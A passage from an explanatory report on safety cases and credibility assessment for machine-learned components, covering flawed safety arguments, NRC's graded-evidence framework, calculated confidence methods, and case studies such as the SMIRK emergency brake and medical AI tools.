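| Citing the wrong standard | The shuttle meets the legal standards for vehicles, which barely cover software. |
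| Assuming a human driver | The analysis of the brakes relies on a driver to press harder if power assistance fails. |
| Testing too little | The team claims a limit of 1 in 10,000 after testing on 3,000 pedestrians. |
| Fixing faults and keeping the mileage | The team corrects each miss but still counts the testing it did before the correction. |
| Using data that careful drivers have shaped | Bus drivers always slow down at a blind bend, so crash records make it look harmless. |
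| Simulating only known situations | Nobody simulates a visitor hidden behind a bunch of balloons. |
| Treating rare events as independent | A carnival fills the route with unfamiliar costumes on a single day. |
| Letting an unchecked part overrule the safety check | The planning software can cancel the scanner's emergency braking. |
| Connecting the stop button to the wrong computer | The emergency button works only if the driving computer responds. |
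| Assuming that sensors fail independently | Heavy rain affects the camera and the scanner together. |
| Requiring perfect supervision | An attendant must catch every miss after hours in which nothing happens. |
| Averaging two plans | One program steers left of a person and the other steers right, so the shuttle goes straight on. |
| Dismissing a hazard as "unrealistic" | The team leaves out a patient who has collapsed on the road. |

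Several of these flaws let a team keep its conclusion whatever happens. If every investigation clears the detector, the team can keep claiming that it has never caused an accident. Developers can also keep their conclusion by rerunning tests until the system passes. *Missing Rare Events in Autonomous Vehicle Simulation* (2019) explains that such a system is free only of the bugs that those tests can find. Developers of a learned component can easily make this mistake by retraining on every failed test image.

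*Other Autonomous Vehicle Safety Argument Observations* (2019) requires a team to analyse a hazard's risk, using data, before leaving it out as unrealistic. Cruise's staff could have applied this rule to the pedestrian whom another car threw into their car's path.

To guard against an overruled safety check, Koopman and colleagues suggest imagining that the unchecked part of the system is malicious and knows the whole design. If that part could then cause harm, the team must build it to a safety standard as well. The shuttle's planning software would fail this test if it could cancel emergency braking.

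The list draws on safety cases the three happened to encounter, so it does not show how common each flaw is. It is most useful as a set of ready-made defeaters.

### Where gaming hides and who pays the assessor

A maturity level is a single digit, so customers cannot tell from it alone whether it is inflated. They could have asked for the findings behind it, but an Indian supplier's chief executive told Koch that fewer than 10% of customers asked for proof. Those who did ask might have received little detail, since one appraiser said that companies wanted detailed findings condensed into slides that could "gloss over important details".

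A manager who can see the evidence can often expose an inflated level quickly. Suppose the shuttle's team claims a 3 for data pedigree although a quarter of the clips still have no known labeller. If the manager checks 20 clips at random, the chance that all 20 have a known labeller is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%.

Spot checks work much less well on an argument. If the fatal gap is on one page out of 300, a reviewer who reads 30 pages at random has a 10% chance of seeing it. Haddon-Cave has seen GSN diagrams that were yards long, and warns of a "false comfort in complexity". But investigators can trace a written argument afterwards. His inquiry could follow H73 through the reports and establish who had left it open and who had called it tolerable.

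The shuttle's team could list all open hazards on the first page of its safety case. That would give people a reason to close hazards on paper, as the ministry's team did with H73, so a reviewer should also ask for the evidence behind each recently closed hazard.

Assessors can also have a financial incentive to give favorable results. Companies paid for their own capability assessments and could use appraisers from their own staff. An appraiser who refused to sell a rating risked losing the work to one who would. One appraiser told Koch that some consultancies in China had promised their clients a level and then expected him to award it. According to the *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, a UL 4600 assessor may also be an employee of the company, and the assessment report states how far the company has met the standard without revealing the contents of the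 safety case. Outsiders therefore cannot check the assessor's work.

Having the customer pay the assessor is not enough either. QinetiQ advised the Ministry of Defence, not the manufacturer, but the ministry's team also wanted the job finished. For the shuttle, it might be better to have the operator's insurer select and pay the assessor, because it would bear much of the cost of an injury.

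## Putting scores and arguments together

A maturity level does not show the reasoning behind it, and a long argument can hide thin evidence. Combining the two methods could ease both problems. One way is to keep the tree of claims and grade the evidence at the end of each branch. Another is to calculate how confident a reader should be in the top claim. Nuclear engineers have tried both approaches on models that have a lot in common with learned components.

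### A safety case with graded evidence

Water cools the fuel rods in a reactor very well while it boils normally. If the power rises too far, vapour builds up against a rod or the film of water on it dries out, and the water then removes much less heat. This change is called a critical boiling transition, and the rod's metal casing may weaken or melt as a result. Engineers use models to predict the power at which the transition will happen.

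Nobody can yet derive a critical boiling transition model entirely from physics. Engineers pick an equation, typically with five to ten inputs such as pressure and flow rate, and fit its coefficients to measurements on bundles of simulated fuel rods. In *Credibility Assessment Framework for Critical Boiling Transition Models*, Kaizer, Anzalone and colleagues give these models no credit for physics beyond what validation demonstrates. They also borrow the terms "training data" and "validation data" from machine learning.

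Kaizer and Anzalone work at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which has reviewed such models since 1975. An experienced reviewer was about to retire and newer ones were slowly relearning the same lessons, so the group wanted to write down what a reviewer should check. It produced a generic safety case that combines Goal Structuring Notation with maturity levels. Kaizer and colleagues published it for comment in March 2019, and the NRC's page for the report still shows that draft.

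They define credibility differently from NASA or Sandia. A model is credible if people can trust it for its intended purpose. Credibility has no degrees, because the decision to use a model is either yes or no. The levels instead grade how sure an assessor can be that a claim is true.

Their introductory example is the claim that it is safe to drive over a bridge. They divide it into two narrower claims, that the bridge can bear the car's weight and that no natural disaster will happen during the crossing. Each must be necessary for the top claim, and together they must be sufficient. Each narrower claim has a ranked list of evidence below it. A commuter might be satisfied with having driven over the bridge yesterday, while a haulier with an oversized load would want much stronger evidence. For natural disasters, the highest level is a report from a time traveller, which nobody can obtain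 but which shows what the evidence would ideally establish.

### From the top claim to a table of levels

The top claim about a boiling model is that the model can be trusted. Three claims support it: the experimental data are appropriate, the engineers generated the model logically, and the model has been sufficiently validated by measuring its error. These divide further into 34 claims, each with its own list of evidence. One of the 34 applies only to boiling-water reactors.

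One path runs down the validation branch. For validation to be sufficient, the validation data must, among other things, be spread appropriately over the conditions in which engineers may use the model. That claim has six parts, and the first is that the team has identified its validation data. It has three levels of evidence:

- **Level 1.** The validation data are the same as the training data.
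- **Level 2.** They are the same, but the team has measured the effect of this by repeatedly splitting the data at random, fitting the model to one part and testing it on the other.
- **Level 3.** The validation data are independent of the training data.

NRC staff have usually accepted level 3, with 20% or 30% of the data held back for validation. At level 1, the team may have to add a penalty to the model's uncertainty, because a model nearly always predicts its training data too well. Kaizer and colleagues put the effect at 2% to 3% even for well-formed models.

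The table below gives this claim and six others from the three branches.

| Claim | Weakest evidence listed | Strongest evidence listed | Level usually accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test facility agrees with an outside source | Its results match a benchmark or known behaviour | Its transition measurements match a credible facility's over the model's whole range | 2 or 3 of 4 |
| The equation contains all the necessary inputs | It contains everything the experiment measured | The team demonstrates this from first principles | 2 of 3 |
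| The team has identified its training data | It trained on all the data | It trained on none of the data | 1 to 3 of 12 |
| The team has calculated the right error | The error is for the model on its own | The model has the same errors on its own and in use | 2 of 3 |
| The team has identified its validation data | They are the training data | They are independent | 3 of 3 |
| The validation data are dense enough | The team checks each input separately | The team checks all inputs together | 2 of 4 |
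| The model is not over-optimistic in some region | Plots of the error against each input show no trend | An automatic search covers all inputs at once | 1 of 3, more recently 2 |

The same level means different things in different rows. A 3 is the best result for validation data but close to the worst for training data. The two rows also do not quite match, because a team that holds back 30% of its data is at level 4 for training data, just outside the range that staff have usually accepted.

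Kaizer and colleagues place nearly all the weight on validation, so a low level for training data matters little. They write that engineers could arguably guess both the equation and its coefficients, and they would see no reason to reject the guess if it behaved sensibly and passed proper validation. This strong position in the dispute over process evidence depends on having a test facility that can reproduce conditions in the reactor, and no laboratory can reproduce a public street as closely.

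The row about the right error concerns the step from component to system. In an experiment, engineers record which rod overheated, but in a safety analysis they calculate the smallest margin anywhere in the fuel. They do this with a larger program that supplies the boiling model's inputs, so the NRC usually wants the error of the model as used inside that program. For the shuttle, the equivalent would be counting gaps long enough to delay braking instead of single missed frames.

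The validation errors also lead to a limit that a plant must respect. For a pressurised-water reactor, the aim is at least a 95% probability, with 95% confidence, that the hottest rod avoids the transition. If the errors follow a normal distribution, engineers calculate

l = μ − kσ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the measured values divided by the predicted ones, and k comes from a published table. Suppose there are 100 measurements, with μ = 1.00 and σ = 0.06. Then k is about 1.93, l is 0.884, and 1/l is 1.131, which engineers might round up to 1.14. In the safety analysis, the heat flux at which the model predicts a transition must then be at least 1.14 times the actual heat flux.

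The regulator had set that aim before anyone assessed a model, so the tree doesn't need a branch on whether the requirement is right. The shuttle's team would need that branch because it started from a faulty box rule.

### Checking combinations of conditions

The two rows about data density and over-optimistic regions are the most useful for learned components. A computer program usually checks only that each input lies between a minimum and a maximum. With two inputs, these limits define a rectangle, but the conditions engineers expect to meet fill a more complicated shape inside it, which one engineer called a "hyper-jelly bean". If a team has low-pressure data only at low flow and high-pressure data only at high flow, both inputs look well covered, but the team has no data for low pressure with high flow.

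At level 2, the team plots every pair of inputs, so six inputs require 15 plots. Kaizer and colleagues know of no method that handles all the inputs together, so the top level is again an ideal.

For decades, NRC staff looked for regions where a model was over-optimistic by plotting its error against one input at a time. Kaizer later proposed a method that examines three inputs together and applies a statistical test to any suspicious region. In recent reviews, this method has revealed several such regions that needed more analysis or testing. The level that staff had accepted for years was therefore too low to expose some problems. A record of what regulators usually accept is a good guide to what they will accept next time, but it does not show that the evidence is good enough.

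The shuttle's team could write a similar list for the claim that its tests cover conditions on the loop. The levels here are invented.

| Level | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | The tests include every kind of light, weather and pedestrian, counted separately. |
| 2 | They include every pair, such as night with rain. |
| 3 | They include every combination of the three, such as a wheelchair user at night in rain. |
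| 4 | They include every combination of everything that affects the detector. |

A team that filmed rain only by day, and filmed at night only in dry weather, would be at level 1. A manager who saw this next to the claim would know to ask for clips of rain at night. The team would still have to choose which conditions to list. A boiling model has a handful of known inputs, while a camera image has millions of pixel values, and nobody knows for certain which features of a scene affect the network's output.

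### What the advisory committee said

Kaizer and Anzalone presented the framework on 7 November 2019 to a panel of independent experts who advise the NRC. The uncorrected transcript, NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* (2019), records a friendly meeting with several serious objections.

A team can add a missing claim when somebody notices it, but Dennis Bley, a committee member, worried that something might have gone badly wrong by then. The example tree, for instance, had no claim about the bridge collapsing from vibration. Anzalone replied that the NRC had enough history with boiling models to be comfortable that the tree was about as complete as it would get, and that the problem would be harder in areas where the agency had less experience. Kaizer was convinced that the tree was not complete, but said that experts could now see it and point out what was missing.

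Joy Rempe suggested adding a box that would force reviewers to look for new information, because otherwise an engineer might follow the process and stop thinking. Kaizer preferred to put such a reminder in the introduction. Rempe's version seems safer because a reviewer who has used the framework many times is unlikely to reread the introduction.

Vesna Dimitrijevic pointed out that the tree requires every claim in a group to hold, whereas in practice one of two might be enough. Anzalone agreed that this was a shortcoming. A team may be very cautious in one part of an analysis to make up for a weakness in another, and the tree gives it no simple way to take credit for that. The shuttle would have this problem because the claims that its camera finds everyone and that its laser scanner finds everyone are not both necessary if either device can trigger the brakes. GSN lets a team argue that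 one is enough, so the limitation comes from the NRC's own rule for dividing claims.

David Petti said that the right level depends on the margin. Weaker evidence about exactly where the transition lies is acceptable for a reactor that operates far from it. Petti also warned that developing such a framework could cost too much in other parts of nuclear safety. Bley added that levels don't show how much each step matters, so a team might put its effort into something unimportant.

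The main practical evidence was the time two reviews took. One reviewer with a strong background in the field assessed a boiling model without the framework. Another with a similar background later did a comparable review with it in less than half the time. This compares only two people on two reviews, and it doesn't show whether they would have found the same problems. But the framework plausibly saved time, since the earlier reviewer had to learn from scratch what to look for. Kaizer said staff had applied the framework four or five times within two or three years, usually with Kaizer and Anzalone as the reviewers.

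Anzalone considered the written reasons one of the framework's greatest strengths. If later data contradict a reason for accepting a model, a reviewer can find that reason and reopen the decision. Bley told the presenters that the framework seemed "better than anything I've seen to get a good review". The committee wrote a letter about the framework on 26 November 2019 and received a response in January, according to NRC's *ACRS 2019 Letter Reports*.

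### Starting from axioms

Kaizer told the committee that the framework was not specific to boiling and, with adjusted levels, should suit any model that people trust because of data. Kaizer now chairs the machine learning subcommittee at ASME, the engineering society that published V&V 40. The subcommittee is trying to write a framework for learned models.

Kaizer's *Credibility Assessment Framework for Machine Learned Models, Revisited*, an undated conference abstract, raises the same objection about completeness as Bley. Most frameworks come from experience, so they are good at catching errors people have made before but may miss new ones. Kaizer proposes starting instead from axioms, statements that must be true of any credible learned model. Assessors would then judge whether the team has reasonably demonstrated each axiom.

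The proposal covers only models that predict physical values. It would suit the network that predicts the speed of a Greenland glacier, but not a network that decides whether an object is a pedestrian. It treats a physics-based model as a special case of a data-driven one, where engineers have knowledge beyond the current data. A single framework could therefore cover both the glacier network and the ice simulation it imitates.

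Axioms would make the search for missing claims more systematic. But someone still has to choose them, and omitting an axiom would do as much harm as omitting a branch. Assessors would also still need to decide how much evidence makes a demonstration reasonable, a question the NRC answers with levels. The abstract doesn't list the axioms, so other engineers cannot yet test them on a model.

The proposal is not a standard. ASME's March 2026 catalogue lists eleven documents on verification, validation and uncertainty, none specifically about machine learning.

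### Measuring the distance to a target

Athe and Dinh, at North Carolina State University, also combined GSN with maturity levels, but they turned the result into a number. *A framework for assessment of predictive capability maturity and its application* starts from Sandia's maturity model and expresses each attribute as a claim in a GSN tree, with a maturity level to show how far the claim holds. Athe and Dinh concentrate on validation, which they judge from the test results, how well the data apply to the intended use, and the quality of the process behind the evidence.

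They then convert the tree into a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each claim has a set of probabilities that depend on the claims or evidence linked to it. An attribute might then have a 60% chance of being at level 2, a 30% chance of level 1 and a 10% chance of level 0, so an assessor no longer has to choose a single level. This records assessors' judgement more honestly when they disagree or have seen only part of the evidence.

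Finally, they assign a value to each level and calculate an "expected distance" between 0 and 1 from the achieved maturity to the target. A simplified, invented example shows how this can help a manager choose what to fix. Suppose two attributes have a target of level 2, and level 1 is worth half as much as level 2. An attribute's distance from its target is then 1 at level 0, 0.5 at level 1, and 0 at level 2.

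| | Chance of level 0 | Chance of level 1 | Chance of level 2 | Expected distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data applicability | 10% | 30% | 60% | 0.25 |
| Process quality | 30% | 0% | 70% | 0.30 |

Process quality is further from its target, so the manager would start there. But if level 1 is worth only a fifth as much as level 2, the distance for data applicability rises to 0.34 and the order reverses. The priorities depend on the values assigned to the levels, as they do when a manager averages levels. Here, though, the team has to state those values, so anyone who disagrees can change them and see whether the priorities change.

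Athe and Dinh demonstrated the method on a program that simulates heat and flow in a reactor, for one of the two kinds of boiling transition that the NRC's framework covers. The demonstration shows that the calculation is feasible. Testing whether the distances mean anything would require checking whether programs with small distances later made smaller errors.

### Ten claims at 95%

Suppose the shuttle's safety case rests on ten claims, all of them necessary, and reviewers are 95% confident in each. If the claims are independent, the chance that all ten are true is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

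The ten claims may not be independent. In the worst case, no two claims are ever false together, so the 5% doubts add up to 50%, leaving a 50% chance that all ten are true. In the best case, the claims are all true or all false together, and the chance is 95%. From the ten figures alone, the reviewers can conclude only that this chance lies between 50% and 95%. To guarantee 95% for the whole argument, whatever the dependence, they would need 99.5% confidence in each claim.

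If the 34 claims in the NRC's tree were independent and we had 95% confidence in each, the chance that all are true would be about 17%. If they are not independent, the chance could be as low as zero. Guaranteeing at least a 95% chance that all are true, without assuming independence, would require about 99.85% confidence in each claim. Few people can tell from reading a report whether they are 99.85% or 99% sure of something.

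The calculation can also discourage detail. A team that makes one broad claim about its data might score 95%. Another team with the same data might divide the claim into five parts and score 95% on each, which multiplies to about 77% if the parts are independent. The second team has explained more but has a lower score. The sensible response is to ask whether 95% was too generous for the broad claim, but a team that has to reach a target may prefer to merge its claims.

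### Bayesian networks and Dempster–Shafer belief

A Bayesian network can represent dependence between claims. Suppose the shuttle's team claims that the detector finds people at night and that it finds them in rain. Both claims rely on tests that use the same labels, and reviewers are 90% sure that the labels are accurate. Each claim has a 98% chance of being true if the labels are accurate and a 50% chance if they are not.

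Each claim then has a 93.2% chance of being true. Multiplying these gives 86.9% for both, but the correct figure is 0.9 × 0.98² + 0.1 × 0.5², or 88.9%. This difference is small. If an audit finds that the labels are unreliable, however, the chance that both claims are true falls to 25%. The network updates both claims at once, whereas people reading two separate test reports might correct only one.

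The drawback is the number of judgements the network needs. A claim that depends on ten yes-or-no claims needs a probability for each of their 1,024 combinations. The NRC's rule settles all of these probabilities by making the upper claim true exactly when all the lower ones are. But somebody still has to estimate how the lower claims depend on each other, and there are rarely data for this.

A single probability also cannot distinguish a lack of evidence from evenly balanced evidence. An assessor who has never seen the labels and one who has studied them for a month might both give a 50% probability that they are accurate. Dempster–Shafer theory allows an assessor to leave some belief uncommitted. After a quick check of the labels, the assessor might assign 0.6 to "accurate" and 0.1 to "inaccurate", and leave 0.3 uncommitted. The belief that the labels are accurate is 0.6, and the plausibility,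 which includes the uncommitted part, is 0.9. A manager can see from a wide gap between these numbers that more checking could change the result.

*An Extension to the Predictive Capability Maturity Model to Assess Model Credibility*, by Neal, Mullins and colleagues, applies this theory to Sandia's scale. Any method of this kind needs a rule for converting levels into belief, which Sandia's criteria do not provide. An assessor may therefore agree that uncertainty quantification is at level 2 without knowing whether that deserves a belief of 0.6 or 0.8.

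The usual way to combine evidence in this theory is Dempster's rule, which assumes that the sources are independent. If two test reports each give a belief of 0.6 and leave the remaining 0.4 unassigned, the combined belief is 1 − 0.4², or 0.84. Five such reports give 0.99. A team that splits one test into five reports can therefore raise the belief from 0.6 to 0.99 without testing anything new.

Dempster's rule can also go wrong when sources conflict. In an example adapted from the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, two experts look for the reason a shuttle failed to detect a pedestrian. One is 99% sure it was the camera, the other is 99% sure it was the planning software, and each gives the remaining 1% to the labels. The rule discards the conflicting beliefs and assigns 100% belief to the labels, which both experts considered a very unlikely cause.

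### The case against calculated confidence

In 2017, Graydon and a NASA colleague, C. Michael Holloway, reviewed proposed methods for calculating confidence in assurance arguments. Proponents had seldom tested their methods with experiments or historical cases, and usually offered an example in which the result looked reasonable. Graydon and Holloway built counterexamples in which the methods gave implausible results, and concluded that the methods need more validation before anyone uses them to help decide whether a critical system is ready for service.

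A defender can fairly reply that a counterexample often reflects a badly built model. If five reports come from one test, the analyst should include that dependence in the network, and the belief will no longer rise to 0.99. But the analyst must already know about the dependence to include it. In a real safety case with hundreds of pieces of evidence, nobody may notice that two reports used the same images, and nobody could tell from the final number.

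Another defence is to use the numbers only to find weak points. At the NRC meeting, Dimitrijevic compared the boiling framework to probabilistic risk assessment, in which engineers calculate the chance of an accident from the chances of individual failures. Dimitrijevic said that after 40 years of these assessments, the numbers matter less than seeing where the main contributions come from. For the shuttle, a calculation that identifies the labels as the largest source of doubt could be useful even if the overall 88.9% is not. However, engineers have no record of how often claims about pedestrian detectors turn out to be false, whereas they can often check a pump's failure rate against records of real pumps.

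Neither reply helps with a missing claim, because the calculation covers only what the team wrote down. If the team left out a claim about people who cross between parked cars, every method above would give the same confidence whether or not the detector finds those people.

### Logic before numbers in Assurance 2.0

Bloomfield and Rushby's approach to assurance arguments, Assurance 2.0, gives numbers a smaller role. They first want each step in the argument to be logically sound, so that if the lower claims are true, the upper one must be true. If a step leaves a gap, the team has to state what would close it and justify that. For example, when the shuttle's team divides its argument by lighting conditions, it must add a claim that the categories cover all the light in which the shuttle runs. The NRC's rule that claims must be necessary and sufficient is similar, but Bloomfield and Rushby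 do not require every lower claim to be necessary.

People then look for defeaters, and the team must answer each one or openly accept it as a remaining doubt. The aim is an argument so well examined that no credible new information would change the decision. Reviewers can judge that an argument meets this demanding standard, but they can't prove it.

Numbers can help a reviewer judge a piece of evidence by comparing how likely it would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false. Suppose a good detector would pass a certain night-time test 99% of the time and a bad one 5% of the time. A pass is then about 20 times as likely from a good detector, and a reviewer who was 50% confident that the detector was good should become about 95% confident. A written labelling procedure might exist for 95% of good detectors and 90% of bad ones, so finding one should raise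 the same reviewer's confidence from 50% to only about 51%. A maturity assessor could easily give both the test report and the procedure a high level, since both may be complete and well reviewed.

A team can still calculate confidence in the whole argument, but only after checking its logic. This avoids one source of implausible results, because a high number can no longer compensate for a step that doesn't follow. The estimates used in the calculation are still judgements, and Graydon and Holloway's demand for validation applies to them too.

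The shuttle's team could combine the more dependable parts of these methods without producing an overall number. It would write the argument and check each step for gaps, then give each claim at the bottom of the argument tree a short list of evidence levels and mark the level it has reached. Reviewers would set the required level for each claim according to the harm that would result if it were false. A manager could quickly see which claims fall short and follow the tree upwards to see what depends on them.

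### Rules for automated driving

Makers of automated vehicles in Europe already have to supply material from both traditions. Under the EU's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, which covers the approval of fully automated vehicles, authorities audit the manufacturer's safety management and the driving system's safety concept. The manufacturer must document that concept and the analysis behind it. This documentation serves many of the same purposes as a safety case, though the regulation does not require a tree of claims or GSN.

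A manufacturer that uses simulation as evidence must also assess the credibility of its simulation tools. Much like NASA's scale, this assessment covers topics such as the origin of the data, validation and uncertainty, but it does not assign levels. UN guidelines on assessing automated driving likewise combine an audit of the manufacturer's safety work with a credibility assessment for simulations.

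The safety concept can depend on a claim that the credibility assessment doesn't support. Suppose the shuttle's maker shows that its simulator reproduces braking distances to within 5%, and the safety concept uses the same simulator to show that the detector works in rain. The credibility assessment may be thorough and the safety concept well argued, but neither supports the claim that simulated rain affects the camera as real rain does. If the maker states that claim in the argument and links it to the relevant part of the credibility assessment, an auditor can see that the evidence is missing.

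## What happened when organisations used them

Manufacturers show this kind of material to auditors but rarely publish it. One safety case that anyone can read in full comes from a two-year Swedish research project. Its subject, SMIRK, is an emergency brake that stops a simulated car when a pedestrian is in the way. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, the team that built it reports what it believes was the first comprehensive use of AMLAS by people other than its authors. (The authors did give the team a workshop.)

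### An emergency brake in a simulator

SMIRK's radar looks for anything the car will hit within four seconds. A neural network then checks the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, a second network, the anomaly detector, checks whether the object resembles the training data, and the car brakes only if it does. The team wanted this second check because braking hard for no reason, for example for a traffic cone, is also a hazard, and the driver can do very little about it. If the system misses a pedestrian, the driver can still brake.

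The team chose very easy conditions: a country road in clear daylight, a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. Even so, the safety case has 34 artefacts, and the data take up 185 GB.

Engineers who had not helped develop the pedestrian detector tested it on about 209,000 images that the developers had not used. The table compares the results with the written requirements.

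| Measurement | Requirement | Detector alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images with a correctly detected pedestrian, within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians, within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per 100 images, within 80 m | At most 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.015 |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

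The team concluded that SMIRK with the anomaly detector met every requirement, but the result in the last row fails the written requirement, which allows two or more misses in at most 1% of sequences. The team tested against a limit of 3%, so it counted 2.3% as a pass. One of the two limits must be wrong. Of all the requirements, this one most resembles the shuttle's limit on gaps in detection.

The anomaly detector caused the failure. It cut false detections within 80 metres from 330 to 23, as intended, but it also raised the number of images with a missed pedestrian from 210 to 2,972. All the additional misses were within 50 metres of the car.

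The team reported results separately for men, women and children. About 92% of the additional misses involved one simulated figure, a male construction worker. The training images had shown two men and a woman in casual or business clothes, so the anomaly detector presumably rejected the worker because he looked too different from them. In the running system a rejection is permanent, so the car would not brake for him at all if the detector rejected him once. SMIRK braked for him in all eight driving tests in which he appeared, but those tests covered only four scenarios, each run twice with slightly different numbers. The team's discussion of weak spots covers distant children and people partly out of view, but not the worker.

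For the driving tests with pedestrians, the team chose 25 scenarios from 2,430 combinations, so that every pair of conditions occurred at least once. SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in all 25 and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres from the car. SMIRK also ignored the cones, cubes and other shapes in 13 more scenarios. The team repeated all 38 scenarios with random changes of up to 10% in the distances, speeds and other numbers, and SMIRK again braked for every pedestrian and for none of the shapes.

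### What the SMIRK team learned

The SMIRK team took some of its limits from elsewhere. It took the 93% from an example in the AMLAS guidance, then checked in simulation that this was good enough. It also used the rule that a box may be no more than 10% too large. Unlike the shuttle's team, it applied this rule only to the labels in its data and set separate limits for missed pedestrians.

Formal inspections improved the requirements. Reviewers from the partner organisations read the documents alone and then compared their findings, which led the team to add requirements that SMIRK must recognise pedestrians whatever their size or appearance. The team also used the separate findings to estimate how much work remained, much as one can estimate how many flaws Greenwell and colleagues' two reviewers missed from the overlap in what they found. The evidence that SMIRK meets the appearance requirement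 is weak, though, because the independent test images contained only three human figures.

Evaluating the detector took more explanation than the team had expected. A detection counts as a false positive if the predicted box overlaps the true one by less than half, even when it contains a pedestrian and braking would be right. Newcomers asked how a detected pedestrian could be a false positive. The team recommends internal training on such terms, since people who misunderstand a metric can easily set the wrong limit for it.

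The simulator made data easy to produce, but nothing appears beside the road unless somebody adds it to a script. The detector therefore had little chance to learn which objects are not pedestrians. The team still considers it an open question how to write data requirements for such negative examples.

The companies were also very reluctant to put their names to anything that might suggest liability. To keep the project going, the team removed most records of which partner did what and added a warning never to use SMIRK in a real vehicle. The team accepts that this weakens the study. A company with a product on the road would have more to lose, which helps explain why so few real safety cases are public.

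### Hospitals and medical software

For *Review of the Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems* (2022), Laher, Brackstone and colleagues asked two makers of medical AI how their practice compared with AMLAS. One company's software helps radiologists decide whether to recall a patient after a mammogram. The other company's software predicts which patients are most likely to need unplanned care, so that staff can coach them. Each company took part in three one-hour workshops.

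Both companies were confident that they could complete the first stage of AMLAS. But neither explicitly derived its model's requirements from the safety requirements of the wider service, and both judged safety mainly by performance. The second company, for example, wanted an area under the curve above 0.80. This means that the model gives a patient who will need unplanned care a higher score than one who won't more than 80% of the time. The target doesn't cover the score at which the company offers coaching, which also affects how many vulnerable patients go without it. The company also warned that engineers might see safety work as a distraction from their main job.

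The English health service then published *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning*, which it last edited in February 2023. The guidance warns that a model with high overall accuracy may still do badly on rare conditions. It advises manufacturers to consult clinicians from the first stage, write a requirement for changes in the data after release, and agree with each hospital who will monitor the model. This advice is a sensible response to what the two companies said, but the guidance doesn't describe anyone following it.

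Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, applied the principles of AMLAS to the AI Clinician, a model that recommends doses for patients with sepsis. They defined four kinds of unsafe decision, such as giving a patient with low blood pressure little or no fluid and no drugs to raise the pressure. In hospital records with 984,269 decision points, doctors had made 21,489 of these unsafe decisions. The original model would have made 20,079, and a version retrained with a penalty for unsafe decisions would have made 18,929, about 6% fewer than the original.

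How much safer this makes the model depends on whether the four definitions are right. Doctors withheld treatment in 54% of cases of low blood pressure, and under one of these definitions all of those decisions were unsafe. Doctors were probably not dangerously wrong that often. Festor and colleagues suggest that they may have tolerated low blood pressure in patients who were otherwise fairly well. The comparison also uses old records, so nobody knows how patients would have fared under the model's advice.

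### A tool already in use

In *A deployment safety case for AI-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis*, Jia, Verrill and colleagues (2025) studied Paige Prostate, which regulators had already approved. It marks suspicious tissue on digital images of biopsies and grades any cancer it finds. Regulators cannot foresee how every hospital will use such a tool, so the team mapped the steps from biopsy to diagnosis at an English hospital and looked for hazards in them. For each hazard, the team drew a diagram of the causes, the consequences and the controls between them. Paterson and colleagues report that the problem of under-marked tissue came to light in this deployment.

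In *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting*, Browning, Colling and colleagues describe a later study of the tool at three English hospitals. It covered 1,613 cases, 1,049 of them reported with help from the AI. The hospitals introduced the tool in phases. Pathologists first worked without it, then recorded their own diagnosis before looking at the AI's. Seeing the AI's diagnosis led them to change the diagnosis or grade for 21 of 386 patients, and five of those changes could have affected treatment. Once pathologists could see the AI's output while they worked, the average case took 30.1 hours less to report than without the tool.

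The study evaluates the tool, not the safety case, so it can't show whether the hazard analysis prevented any harm. But having pathologists commit to a diagnosis first is an easy way to collect evidence, because every disagreement leaves a record.

### Models that AMLAS does not fit well

The AI Clinician learned by reinforcement, in which developers reward good decisions and penalise bad ones. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts AMLAS for this kind of learning and tries it on a delivery vehicle. The order of the stages caused a difficulty because developers set the reward in the fourth stage, but the reward affects where the vehicle explores and therefore what data it collects, which is the subject of the third. The paper leaves this overlap to future work with a physical robot.

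Some newer driving systems also take instructions in ordinary language. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) argues that earlier work on safety cases for learned components, including SMIRK, is hard to apply to these systems. A requirement such as "find pedestrians within 80 metres" does not cover what the car should do when a passenger asks for something dangerous.

### What driverless-vehicle companies publish

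Aurora, which develops self-driving trucks, published its safety case framework in 2021. The top claim is that its vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. Five claims support it: the vehicle is proficient, fail-safe, continuously improving and resilient, and the company is trustworthy. The framework gives outsiders a useful outline of the argument, but they would need the supporting evidence to judge whether it holds.

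Waymo described its approach in a 2023 paper, which Paterson and colleagues list among works that cover the whole system without going into detail about the learned parts. Readers therefore cannot learn from it how many consecutive frames Waymo's pedestrian detector may miss, or how the company arrived at that limit. Waymo has also commissioned outside audits. These should carry more weight than its own assurances, but the public cannot check an auditor's conclusion without seeing the evidence.

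Neither a published framework nor a general description shows that a company meets UL 4600, so outsiders can't tell where the company departs from the standard unless it tells them.

Wagner and Carlan, who work for a consultancy that advises such companies, published the first nine levels of their template for a UL 4600 safety case because they think safety should not be a competitive advantage. They write that regulators often receive "incomplete and optimistic views of risk". They also warn companies against using later bug fixes as an excuse to launch with low standards, or the fact that good practice for machine learning is still developing as an excuse to neglect ordinary safety engineering.

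Wagner and Carlan's approach allows a company to launch before it has enough data to show that its vehicles are safer than human drivers. The company must instead rely on testing, careful engineering, a good safety culture and feedback from the road. They acknowledge that confidence in the safety performance indicators will be low at launch because there will be too little data. They do not report how any company fared with the template.

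### Graded scales and checklists

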